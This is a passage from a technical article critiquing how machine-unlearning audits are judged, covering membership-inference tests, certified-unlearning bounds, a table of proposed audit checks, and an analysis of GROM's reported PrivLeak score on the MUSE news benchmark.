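| Unroll | 0.30 | 99.2% | 4% |

Unroll subtracts an estimate of the forget set's contribution to training. It matches the retrained model on the attack, but the test classified almost all of its forgotten groups as training data. Unroll's accuracy on the forget set already showed a difference from the retrained model. The random-label model was nearly as accurate on the forget set, yet it passed the test on 83% of its groups, so the test can also miss a difference that is visible in accuracy.

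The explanation for these results is weaker than the results themselves. The order of examples within each half is arbitrary, so shuffling pairs them at random. Averaged over all shuffles, HSIC comes to

n²(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (n − 1)³,

where *n* is the number of examples in each half, and *a* and *b* are the average similarities within the two halves. Nothing in this formula depends on a link between the halves. The paper's proof has a related gap. It discards three of four terms because the halves are independent once the split is fixed, but the same reasoning would remove the fourth. The test may really be detecting how tightly the model clusters examples it trained on, which could still be a useful signal.

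The test's assumptions also limit what a pass can show. The auditor needs access to the activations and two reference groups, one known to be in the retain set and one known to be unseen, that are otherwise similar to the forget set. The groups also have to be large, so nobody could use the test to check one person's medical record. On retrained ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, the test's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 with 400 examples and 0.97 with 2,000. For a simpler network trained on pictures of house numbers, the scores were 0.50 and 0.73.

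The metric also does not reliably penalise overshoot. If a forgotten group's values overlap with neither reference group's, the two distances tie at their maximum, and the published procedure counts a tie as forgotten. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that general damage to a model can look like unlearning. They usefully check whether the test can distinguish the two reference groups. It couldn't in one early layer of a network, so they left that result out.

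### What a certificate offers instead

Certified unlearning avoids choosing an attack at all, because its (ε, δ) guarantee covers every test. Tu and colleagues show that such a certificate also limits the advantage in their game:

advantage ≤ 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)).

With δ near 0, the limit is 0.10 at ε = 0.1, 0.30 at ε = 0.3 and 0.76 at ε = 0.8. It reaches 1 at ε ≈ 1.1, and beyond that it rules out nothing. The private models in the CIFAR-10 experiment had an ε of 50 or more, so this theorem can't explain their good scores.

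A separate experiment tested a certified method on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. The measured advantage was 0.010 at ε = 0.8 and 0.003 at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining. Either the method leaks far less than its certificate permits, or the attacks were too weak to detect all of the leakage. Earlier audits of certified methods left the same ambiguity.

The certificate is only as good as its assumptions:

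- **The loss has the right shape.** It usually has to be convex, or meet other conditions that a developer has to check.
- **The training procedure is the right one.** A certificate usually covers training and unlearning together, so a developer can't simply attach one to a model that is already trained.
- **The errors stay within budget.** The method for linear classifiers adds up the error from each deletion and has to retrain when the total exceeds a limit.
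- **The developer really ran the algorithm.** A bug, the wrong data or too little noise would invalidate the result without changing the proof.

Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider ran an agreed procedure, but not that the procedure removes the data's influence or that the provider didn't keep a copy of the old model.

### Seven properties, with tests that could fail

For most large models, then, developers still have to measure. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) compares verification methods along seven dimensions, including their theoretical guarantees, the access they need and whether they can check single examples. That helps an auditor choose a method. Judging a zero that someone has already reported calls for more specific requirements, and the failures described so far suggest these:

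| A trustworthy zero … | A test it could fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| penalises both directions | Leave half the forget set untouched and push the other half far past unseen data. The score should not be near zero. | Little |
| has a matched baseline | Score a second retrained model, which should get about zero. Check whether a classifier that never uses the model can separate the two sets. | Retraining |
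| is calibrated on unlearned models | Unlearn known examples with the same method. The attack should do about as well as one built from such models. | Many reference models |
| reports single examples | Secretly keep 2% of the forget set. Those examples should stand out. | Reference scores for each example |
| shows its power on a known leak | Plant the smallest leak that matters. Most repeats of the audit should find it. | Extra leaking models |
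| states its uncertainty over seeds | Repeat the unlearning and the retraining. The whole interval should stay within a margin chosen in advance. | Repeated training |
| was not used to tune the method | Fix all settings, then use new forget and holdout sets. The score should stay near zero. | Data kept aside |

Calibration takes the most compute, because a U-LiRA audit with ten reference models in each group needs 20 training runs. Training the original and retrained models with five seeds each could add ten more, although some models can serve both purposes. A full audit therefore makes most sense on small models, for a method the developer will use many times.

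Setting data aside also leaves less for training. Tu and colleagues reserved half of CIFAR-10 for reference models and part of the rest for their holdout set. The resulting classifier was 66% accurate, while one trained on the full dataset reached 85%. An audit that uses fresh data for every purpose may therefore test a model noticeably different from the one people use.

Publishing single-example scores by name would compromise privacy by revealing whose data was in the forget set. An auditor can instead publish the distribution without names and show each person only their own score, but outsiders then have to trust the auditor more.

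Evidence of deletion can create a similar conflict. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want a provider to be able to show that it acted on a request. Their audit statistic measures how much less likely a text is under the unlearned model than under the original, averaged over its tokens. They train the model on this statistic, penalizing it whenever a forgotten text falls short of a set margin. Audit scores rose by more than 0.30 for three methods that had lacked the signal, but leakage to outsiders got worse. To hide the signal, they let the original model write the answers and reject drafts that the statistic would flag.

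Tiwary and colleagues say openly that they build the signal into training. But when a developer trains a model on a statistic, a good value of that statistic mostly shows that the training worked. An auditor needs a different statistic to find out what else changed.

An unlearning method can also decide when to stop without using benchmark scores. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that developers usually train for a fixed time, save several checkpoints and pick one by evaluating them afterwards. Their margin self-correction method instead compares each next token in the forget set with the model's most likely alternatives. It stops when the share of positions where the forget-set token no longer dominates, averaged over the forget set, is high enough. This decision doesn't use PrivLeak, so PrivLeak remains a fairer test of the chosen checkpoint, provided that nobody used it to set the thresholds.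 However, the stopping rule doesn't account for what a retrained model would predict, and an average over the forget set can hide a few texts that the model still predicts well.

### GROM's −3.80 on the news articles

*GROM*, published in August 2026, is a good case for these tests. It reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 on the *MUSE* news articles, which is inside the ±5 pass band. If the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, as in the original benchmark, the AUC of GROM's unlearned model was 0.452.

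GROM calculates one change to the weights of four late layers, with no iterative training. The change makes the next token in a forgotten article less likely, especially if that token is much more common in the forget set than in the retain set. These are some of its results:

| Model | PrivLeak | PrivLeak at 4 bits | Knowledge of the forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −98.71 | −99.8 | 62.93 | 54.31 |
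| Retrained | 0 | −2.1 | 33.32 | 53.79 |
| SimNPO | 72.93 | −99.8 | 44.84 | 39.65 |
| GROM | −3.80 | 0.5 | 24.01 | 26.37 |

Several facts support this result. The benchmark split the articles at random, and PrivLeak can detect over-unlearning as well as under-unlearning. The original model's score of −98.71 shows that the attack can detect a complete leak. The result also held after compression to four bits, which restored almost all of SimNPO's leak.

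But the model lost about half its utility and has less knowledge of the forgotten articles than a retrained model. So, as with the destroyed gradient-ascent model, some of the improvement in PrivLeak may come from the model getting worse at predicting any news.

GROM's ranking depends heavily on PrivLeak. The published Final Scores for the news articles match a formula in which utility counts for half and PrivLeak for a sixth, with the rest split between the two memorisation scores. By that formula, GROM comes first of six methods, with 55.9 points to SimNPO's 49.8. If PrivLeak's weight were shared between the two memorisation scores instead, GROM would come fourth with 53.3 points and SimNPO would lead with 58.0.

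*GROM* reports seed variation on two other benchmarks, but its *MUSE* table gives one value per method and no spread over seeds. Its tables list Final Scores of 55.93 and 55.49 for what appears to be the same configuration on the news articles, which may indicate how much a repeat could change the result. If PrivLeak alone caused that difference, it would have changed by 2.6 points, more than the 1.2 points between −3.80 and the edge of the pass band. Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 1,000 articles in each set, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, or 2.8 points of PrivLeak, though some of this error would cancel because both models are tested on the same articles.

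PrivLeak uses no reference models that have been through unlearning and gives no results for individual articles. *GROM* calculates a number for each forgotten example on TOFU, but this number measures how much the example contributed to the change in the weights. It had almost no correlation with how strongly the original model had memorised the answer. The method may therefore unlearn some weakly memorised examples too much and some strongly memorised ones too little, and those errors could cancel in an average.

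PrivLeak's role in the design is less clear. The paper explains that it edits one type of weight matrix rather than another partly because only that choice moved membership leakage on the long texts. It lists an edit strength of 370 for the news articles but doesn't explain how the team chose it. As with the stopping point in gradient ascent, someone could adjust the strength until PrivLeak came close to zero. This doesn't show that anyone picked 370 for its PrivLeak score, but testing the same settings on a new random split of the articles would make the question less important.

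GROM takes about 0.3 minutes to apply on one high-end graphics processor, so repeating the unlearning step with 100 different seeds would take about half an hour, plus evaluation time. Testing new forget sets would take longer, because each would need its own original and retrained models.
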